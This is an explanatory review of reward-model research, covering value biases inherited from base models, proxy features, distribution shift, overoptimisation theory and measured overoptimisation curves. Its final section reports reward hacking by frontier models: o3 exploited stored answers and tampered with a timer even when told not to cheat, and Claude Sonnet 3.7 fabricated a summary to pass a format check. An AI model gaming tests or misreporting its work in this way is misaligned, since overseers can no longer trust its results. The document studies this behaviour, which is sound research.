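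### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models trained on the same feedback disagree when they start from different language models. Feedback alone therefore doesn't determine what a reward model values.

They ask a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and have a reward model score many possible words. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had scored every item in the vocabulary. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

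The 2026 study tests ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. It uses word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value: agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, friendship, family). When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

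These ten models also differ in size and training data, which might explain the gap. So Christian and colleagues looked for the same gap in the language models before any reward training. Llama gave agency words higher probability than Gemma did, in both the chat and pretrained versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model turns a policy π₁ into a policy π₂ proportional to π₁ · exp(βr). Up to a constant and a scale, the reward that would turn one model into the other is therefore log π₂ − log π₁. Very improbable strings dominate this raw difference. A string whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gains 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 60% gains only 1.8. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the difference by the average of the two probabilities,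 which reduces the improbable string's score almost to zero and the word's to 0.63. By this measure, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen, leaned even further towards communion, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with the others. Another group's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve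 the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

A related bias shows up in full-length answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers separated the models by training data.

The reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in how highly they score love and freedom, but these results don't suggest that Llama lacks the concept of love or Gemma the concept of freedom. Ordinary preference data rarely includes questions about the greatest thing in the world, so feedback may do little to determine these scores, leaving them to reflect the base model's tendencies. That makes this a case of misgeneralisation, and a serious problem for the idea that feedback only has to select among existing concepts.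 It is less clear how much this matters for everyday answers, because one-word replies are an unusual test and all ten models score well on standard benchmarks.

### Shared words, different concepts

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) doubt an earlier step in the argument. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values, and that using the same words is weak evidence that they share concepts.

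The paper's main argument comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "a stage in a rabbit's life", and everything the linguist observes fits all three. In another example, a young child watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short glass and a tall one, and believes the tall glass has more. The child and an adult can both want a fair division and still disagree about which division is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume. The paper also cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow in the background.

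Quine's problem applies to people too, yet they still understand each other. Rane and colleagues attribute this to humans' similar bodies, senses and experiences, which make wild misreadings unlikely, and to conversation, in which people correct the remaining ones. They are hopeful about models that also learn from images and physical interaction. They say nobody knows whether RLHF encourages human-like concepts at all, since it acts on behaviour.

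Probing gives only partial evidence that large pretrained models have the concepts people care about. If a probe separates true statements from false ones, the model has something that matches truth on the statements tested. But that could be a different concept, such as "what a well-informed person would say", which matches truth on those statements and differs elsewhere. Whether one set of concepts can be translated into another is a separate question with its own formal conditions.

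People disagree about what some concepts mean, including love and democracy, two examples from Rane and colleagues. Pretraining probably supplies too many versions of these concepts, because predicting what different people write means representing how each of them uses the word. For example, one writer may use "fair" to mean equal shares, while another uses it to mean shares in proportion to work. Feedback is then needed to select a version, but the raters disagree about which one is right. Pooling their comparisons settles this by something like a vote, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. In cases the comparisons don't cover, the result may depend on the base model's leanings.

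The argument from prediction gives little reason to expect models to have new or rarely discussed concepts. Pretraining favours a concept only as far as it improves predictions of text, so a model with limited capacity loses almost nothing by leaving out a concept that helps with one word in a billion. People seldom write down exactly how close a robot with a knife can come before they feel uneasy, and no older text describes a rule that a hospital adopted last week. A model may still have the parts of such a concept, like distance and heat in the stove example, but feedback would then have to teach it how to combine them.

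Published probing work mostly covers properties with many labelled examples, such as grammar, factual truth and correct mathematics. Models are most likely to lack concepts that people rarely write about, but these are also the hardest to test for because they usually have few labelled examples.

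## How do reward models judge new cases when the concept people used is missing or ignored?

A reward model that lacks or ignores a concept judges new cases by its proxy features, so its scores are right only where those features still match the concept. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that were held back from training but come from the same source as the training data. The proxies work on these comparisons too, so accuracy stays high. The errors appear when the model scores a different kind of case.

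### Why held-out accuracy stays high

If the long answer in the length example is instead the accurate one in 99% of training pairs, a reward model that represents only length agrees with raters on 87.3% of new pairs from the same source. A model that rewarded accuracy itself would agree on 88.1%. On a test set of 1,770 comparisons, chance typically shifts the measured agreement rate by about 0.8 percentage points, which is as large as the difference between the two models.

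In about 18 of those 1,770 pairs, the short answer is the accurate one. They would reveal the problem, because the length-only model agrees with raters on only 11.9% of such pairs. But a developer would have to know that accuracy was the concept to check to pick them out.

Distribution shift can expose the error in two ways. The proxy and the concept may coincide less often, for example when long answers are no longer the accurate ones. Or a feature may take values far outside its range in the training data, and a weight that had little effect in training then dominates the score.

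More informative feedback doesn't remove the problem. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward model for a simple grid world learned from the true numerical rewards instead of from comparisons. It closely matched the true reward on moves from its training environment, but gave significantly different values when that environment was changed.

### Accurate reward models and failed robots

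Jeremy Tien and colleagues studied the problem systematically in their 2022 paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robots and knew the true reward for each, so they could generate correct comparisons and measure how well each robot actually performed. One robot arm reached for a target, another fed a person with a spoon, and a third scratched an itch on a person's arm.

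The researchers recorded 324 paths by an expert robot, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of paths and trained a reward model, a small neural network, on the resulting 52,326 comparisons. They tested it on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new paths, then trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
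|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave a higher reward to the failing robot than to the robot trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward model, not in the robot's training.

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster rotation was slightly correlated with higher reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. None of the training paths included such fast spinning, so the weight did little harm on held-out comparisons. In the feeding task, the model rewarded a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two are the same when the spoon is in front of the face, and most training paths approached from there. Behind the head, the difference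 is negative, so the model scored a spoon there higher than one at the mouth.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. Held-out accuracy was also an unreliable guide for choosing between reward models. When the researchers added noise to the choices, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%.

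The reward models in the table received all the information they needed, so the errors in reaching and feeding are closest to cases where a concept is available but unused. A network can easily compute distance from a signed difference, but this one didn't. Performance on reaching improved greatly when the researchers removed inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and rotation speed. The same step did not help with feeding, where the misleading input did affect the true reward.

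Tien and colleagues also created a missing concept by hiding the food from the reward model. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had full information, but only 4.0% of the time when it had no information about the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth, and also on a joint angle and two motor commands that had nothing to do with the true reward. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the information was needed only to judge the behaviour.

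The missing concept was detectable on the training paths using EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on which behaviour is best. On those paths, the reward model without the food was 0.684 away from the true reward, compared with 0.165 for the one with full information. Noisy choices had the opposite effect there. The reward model trained on them was closer to the true reward on the training paths than one trained on clean choices (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the paths that robots took later (0.164 against 0.130). Developers can't normally use EPIC because it requires the true reward, which is available in a simulation but not for human values.

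The scratching task shows that a concept can be hard to extract even when the inputs contain it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs covered all of this, but it still failed with more data, a larger network, error-free choices and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply only when the inputs included a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

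### Training a new agent on an old reward

Robotics researchers often train the reward model and the policy together. The policy produces new behaviour, people compare samples of it, and the reward model learns from their choices. Each round can correct the reward model's errors about the policy's latest behaviour, so the policy may end up behaving well even if the reward model is wrong about most other behaviour.

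In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new policy from a random start. Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each run used 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward. The runs differed in how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, with total training ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps.

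Longer training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. The researchers did ten runs at each setting and trained five new policies per run, so the trend is unlikely to come from one lucky or unlucky start. In a typical run with 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between good runners. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered good and bad running more evenly. The new policies probably did worse after longer training because the reward model had learned little about bad running, and every new policy starts out running badly. The trend did not appear in a small grid world.

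In another experiment, an agent earned its reward by staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely entered the other room, so the reward model's scores there were almost arbitrary, and some were higher than any in the correct room. New policies trained on a single reward model performed inconsistently, and some earned almost no reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduces arbitrary errors like these, but not errors that the models share, like the ones Eisenstein and colleagues found in language models.

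No concept was missing in either experiment, since the reward models' inputs completely determined the true reward. A failed retraining test is good evidence that a reward model misjudges unfamiliar behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a missing concept, an unused one, or too few examples of bad behaviour.

### From one preference dataset to another

For language models, researchers can test the effect of distribution shift by training a reward model on one set of preferences and testing it on another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does this with six datasets, three on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

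The study follows the weak-to-strong design of Burns and colleagues: a small model with 1 to 2 billion parameters labels half of each dataset's training comparisons for a student with 8 billion. The researchers test the student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category. They also train 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels. These are the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

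| Test dataset | Student trained on the small model's labels | Same model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | Same model trained on the test dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |

The last column matters because some datasets are easier than others, so a raw change in accuracy can hide or exaggerate a loss. A Llama model trained on RAIL got 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself got 89.3%.

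Across all the datasets and two model families, students scored on average 1.0 point below a model trained on the test dataset's own labels when the dataset was familiar, and 6.4 points below when it was unfamiliar. The small model's mistakes don't explain most of the 6.4-point gap, because 5.2 points remain when the students are trained on the original labels.

Length is not the proxy that failed in the worst case above. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 56% of HelpSteer3 pairs. A rule that always picked the longer answer would therefore have beaten chance on both datasets, and also the student's 54.4%.

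The researchers suspected that fine-tuning had distorted useful features of the pretrained model, so they penalized the squared difference between the student's last-layer features and those of the original model. This reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. They also trained linear probes on the features of the HelpSteer3 students, using HelpSteer3's original labels. The penalty raised the probes' accuracy from 71.1% to 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and from 55.1% to 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore made some relevant information harder to extract.

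That accounts for only part of the loss. The study can't isolate the cause of the rest because the datasets differ in their prompts, answer style and judges. People chose between two answers for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each pair for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the answers for UltraFeedback. If the judges had different ideas of helpfulness, a reward model that had perfectly learned the idea behind one dataset would still lose accuracy on another. The paper describes the shift as compound and doesn't claim to have isolated a cause.

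### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a reward model will rank new answers correctly. In this account, correct ranking depends on two quantities.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the two answers' scores, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in this difference is smaller than the true margin. Moderate errors therefore don't change how it ranks pairs with large margins.

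Connectivity measures how well the training pairs pin down the reward on the test answers. Let f and g be any two reward functions that the model could learn, and let Δf and Δg be the score differences they give to a pair. Then

λ = the smallest possible value of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g),

where E_train is the average over training pairs and Var_test is the average variance of f − g across test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is low if two reward functions agree on nearly all training pairs but disagree about the test answers, because the comparisons then give little reason to prefer one to the other.

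A proxy feature and the concept it stands in for are such a case. Suppose an encoder with a linear head represents both accuracy and length, and the two properties are independent and equally common among the test answers. If the long answer is accurate in a fraction q of the training pairs, with q at least one half, connectivity is 8(1 − q). It is 4 when q is 50%, 1.6 at 80%, 0.08 at 99% and zero at 100%, where the comparisons cannot distinguish accuracy from length.

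The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy. With high probability, and for any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − D · C / (k²λ),

where D is a constant and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. When q rises from 80% to 99%, the term subtracted becomes 20 times as large.

This explains how a concept can go unused, but we can't use connectivity to detect a missing one. If the encoder represents only length, f and g can differ only in their weight on length, and every training pair helps determine that weight. Connectivity is then 4 whatever q is, even though the model will reward length instead of accuracy. The bound above doesn't apply, because it assumes the model could learn the true reward.

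Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on real data by training a linear head on the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested every head on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin of the learned reward | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
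| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had a smaller margin than the first two datasets but did better, which the paper attributes to SHP's higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

Because the encoder was frozen, all four heads used the same features. The head trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy with them. The other three scored 4 to 8 points lower, and missing concepts cannot explain that gap, because the features contained the necessary information and those heads had not learned to use it from their training comparisons. The UltraFeedback head's errors on the remaining 17.8% of cases could have any cause.

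The test is weaker as evidence for the theory. It has only four data points, one of which is the test domain itself. PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF, but its accuracy is no worse. The margins are those of the learned reward, so they can be large for the wrong reason. The test labels also came from another reward model built on Llama, so "accuracy" here includes agreement with any proxies that model uses. In the paper's synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

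### Length, jargon and flattery

These dataset tests don't identify the features that a language reward model relies on. Researchers can do that by changing one property of an answer and leaving the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to exaggerate the property, then rewrote the result back, so that both versions in a pair had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

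The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of preference data. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Averaged across the five properties, the correlation between having more of a property and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

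To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate slight preferences like these.

Part of that exaggeration may come from how the study counts preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a feature that wins 54.4% of otherwise balanced comparisons has a weight of about 0.18. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model with that weight will always score the one with jargon higher, even though it correctly predicts that people choose that answer 54.4% of the time. The study records only which answer scored higher, so it can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

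The researchers then tried to remove the biases. They took pairs in which neither answer had the property, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the results. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied widely:

| Property | Change in disagreement with people | Likely status of the better concept |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points | Missing or unused |
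| Jargon | −17.1 points | Missing or unused |
| Length | −3.4 points | Unclear, because longer versions can also contain more information |
| Flattery | +3.8 points | Unclear, because people were split |
| List formatting | +4.7 points | Not applied by the raters, if lists are a poor guide to quality |

Vagueness and jargon are the clearest proxies, because people did not share the reward models' preference for them. The models improved after retraining, which shows that they could learn to recognise both properties, but they may not have had or acquired the concept people used instead, such as whether an answer is specific or easy to understand. In every new training pair, the vagueness or jargon appeared only in the rejected answer, so a model could do well by penalising jargon without representing clarity. Probing the models for clarity and specificity before and after retraining would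 help to settle whether they had these concepts.

Length is harder to interpret because the pairs don't fully isolate it. In the paper's example, the short answer mentions that exercise reduces stress, while the long one adds types of exercise, a daily duration and a stress hormone. A reward model could prefer the long answer for its detail rather than its length.

The reward models preferred the flattering version less often than people did, but still disagreed with the majority of three people on 40.6% of pairs. People chose the flattering version about half the time. If their choices on each pair were close to random, the majority's choice would be too, and even an ideal reward model would often disagree with it. Large chatbots that the researchers used as judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the flattering version much more often, in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

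List formatting is the only property on which the reward models mostly agreed with people, with 12.6% disagreement before retraining. The models preferred the formatted version in 89.5% of pairs, and the people in the study preferred it about as often. If lists don't make answers better, the error is in the human judgements. Retraining moved the models away from what people chose.

When the researchers retrained the models, disagreement over vagueness fell by more than 20 points, but the average score on RewardBench barely changed. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed both the bias and its reduction.

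## What happens when a system is optimised against such a reward model?

Optimising a system against a reward model that lacks a concept often improves its behaviour at first and later makes it worse. Early on, the system can earn more reward by showing more of both the proxy feature and the concept. But the highest scores go to behaviour with an extreme amount of the proxy, whether or not the concept is present, and a strong optimiser finds that behaviour. An error that barely affected the reward model's accuracy then leads to reward hacking.

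### How optimisation finds a rare error

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose people want informative answers but the reward model represents only length. Ordinary answers have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their length tracks their value so closely that the reward model gives each one a score equal to its true value. One answer in 10,000 is very long because it repeats itself. Its true value is 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 2.

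This reward model ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. A test set of 1,770 comparisons would have a 70% chance of containing no repetitive answer at all. Best-of-n sampling finds one anyway:

| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one is repetitive | Average score of the answer kept | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
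| 1,000 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The score keeps rising while the true value collapses, so a developer who watches only the score gets no warning.

Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which here means the gap between the true value a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. The reward model's average error in the example is 0.0002. If only one answer in a million were repetitive, the average error would be 0.000002, but a system that fully maximised the reward would still write only repetitive answers, and its regret would be 1, the worst possible.

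If every kind of answer makes up at least a fraction p of the training data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. The error on any one kind is then at most the average error divided by p. Regret is at most twice that, because the reward model may overrate the chosen behaviour and underrate the best one. With p at 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.000005. Most possible texts are far rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the guarantee has little practical use for language models.

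Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons converges on the true reward if that reward is linear in known features, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. A policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail, but one trained on a pessimistic version, which lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Pessimism offers less protection against a missing concept, because the data can leave almost no uncertainty about the weight in a length-only reward model even when that weight is wrong.

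### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when leaving something out of a reward must eventually do harm. They assume the following:

- The world has L attributes, and people's utility U rises with every one of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
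- The robot's reward depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- Every attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot keeps optimising until its reward is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the robot could not yet be in a final state.

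Suppose people value √a + √b, where a and b can't be negative and can't add up to more than 1, but the reward is a alone.

| State (a, b) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 1.38 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At the start, 0.4 of the resources are unused, so the robot can raise a to 0.7 without lowering b, and people are better off. After that, it can only raise a by lowering b. The true value falls, though it stays above its starting level until a passes 0.99. The robot never reaches the best possible state, (0.5, 0.5), which has a value of 1.41. Even this path depends on luck, since the reward gives the robot no reason to leave b alone while resources are still unused.

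The damage in this example is limited because b can't go below zero. The second theorem states that utility can end up below any given level if some attribute missing from the reward can fall low enough. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when, for each utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

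Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Suppose people value 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b), again with a + b at most 1. The starting state (0.3, 0.3) is worth 0.52. If b can fall to −3, the robot finishes at (4, −3), which is worth −18.1. If b can fall to −5, the final state is worth −146.4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values their sum. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement. If the reward is their sum, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of 14.1, whereas an equal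 split among all four would give 20.

The theorem fails when its assumptions do:

- *The attributes don't compete.* If a and b each have their own limit of 0.5, raising a takes nothing from b. From (0.3, 0.3) the robot can reach (0.5, 0.3), and the value rises from 1.10 to 1.25.
- *The missing attribute can't fall far.* If b can't go below 0.2, the robot ends at (0.8, 0.2), which is worth 1.34. That is below the peak but better than the start.
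- *One attribute fully makes up for another.* If people value a + b instead of the square roots, the final state (1, 0) is worth 1, compared with 0.6 at the start.
- *The robot stops early.* At (0.7, 0.3) it has done only good.

Learned reward models fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely. The theorem's reward contains only things that people value, whereas a reward model may also reward length or jargon, so optimisation can start to do harm sooner. But a proxy can protect a missing concept if the system can't easily satisfy the proxy without also satisfying the concept.

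### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and falls as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

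They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 samples. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes the later losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples.

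The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

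Results for single questions were much less regular than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the method is limited by the gold model's own errors, which the experiment treats as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want.

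The reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality. It did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so length was at most one of the proxies involved.

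Aouad and colleagues added the amount of feedback to the picture. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more optimisation can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. More comparisons raise this ceiling only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

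They tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n in best-of-n sampling. A constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxies, a log M curve fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

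### A gap does not prove that a concept is missing

A gap between proxy and true reward can come from noise alone. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and the true values and errors follow normal distributions with the same variance. Among answers that score 4 points above average, the average true value is only 2 points above average, because selecting for high scores favours both better answers and answers whose errors raised their scores. Halving each score's distance from the average would close this gap without giving the reward model a new concept or changing the ranking of any two answers.

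Aouad and colleagues' model leads to the same conclusion. Each possible answer in the model has its own independent value, so there are no concepts to represent or miss, but limited feedback still limits what optimisation can achieve.

A fall in true reward is stronger evidence than a gap between true reward and the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that if the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise, true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. They mainly attribute the fall they observed to optimisation moving answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, and they compare it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. But they did not examine which concepts the proxies represented, and a proxy that had every relevant concept could also produce a fall if it made large arbitrary errors on unfamiliar answers or failed to use one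 of those concepts.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues used on image classifiers, could help separate these explanations. If retraining only the reward head on new comparisons of the optimised answers let it rank other such answers correctly, the encoder must already have contained the information. If not, the concept would probably be absent or hard to extract. Gao and colleagues did not run this test.

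### When the policy has the concept

In many recent cases of reward hacking, the policy can label its own behaviour as unwanted. The policy therefore has the relevant concept, and the concept's absence from the reward model explains why the reward favours the behaviour.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the clearest examples. In one, METR asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer already stored by the scoring system, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

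METR found the behaviour in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, including all 21 runs of a task called Optimize LLM Foundry, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. On the research tasks, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier or given the model the idea.

METR also tried adding instructions to the Optimize LLM Foundry task, with 20 runs for each version:

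| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each version had 20 runs, so the differences between these rates could easily be due to chance. But cheating remained common in every version, so an unstated wish can't be the main cause.

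It is less clear what o3's answers reveal about its reasoning while it worked. On some tasks it reliably said that its cheating did match the user's intentions. METR also suggests that a model may treat an evaluation as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the label "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

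Later evidence suggests that training with reinforcement learning makes the behaviour more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent could raise its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented the missing summary.

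Every leading model they tested did such things in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited its task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

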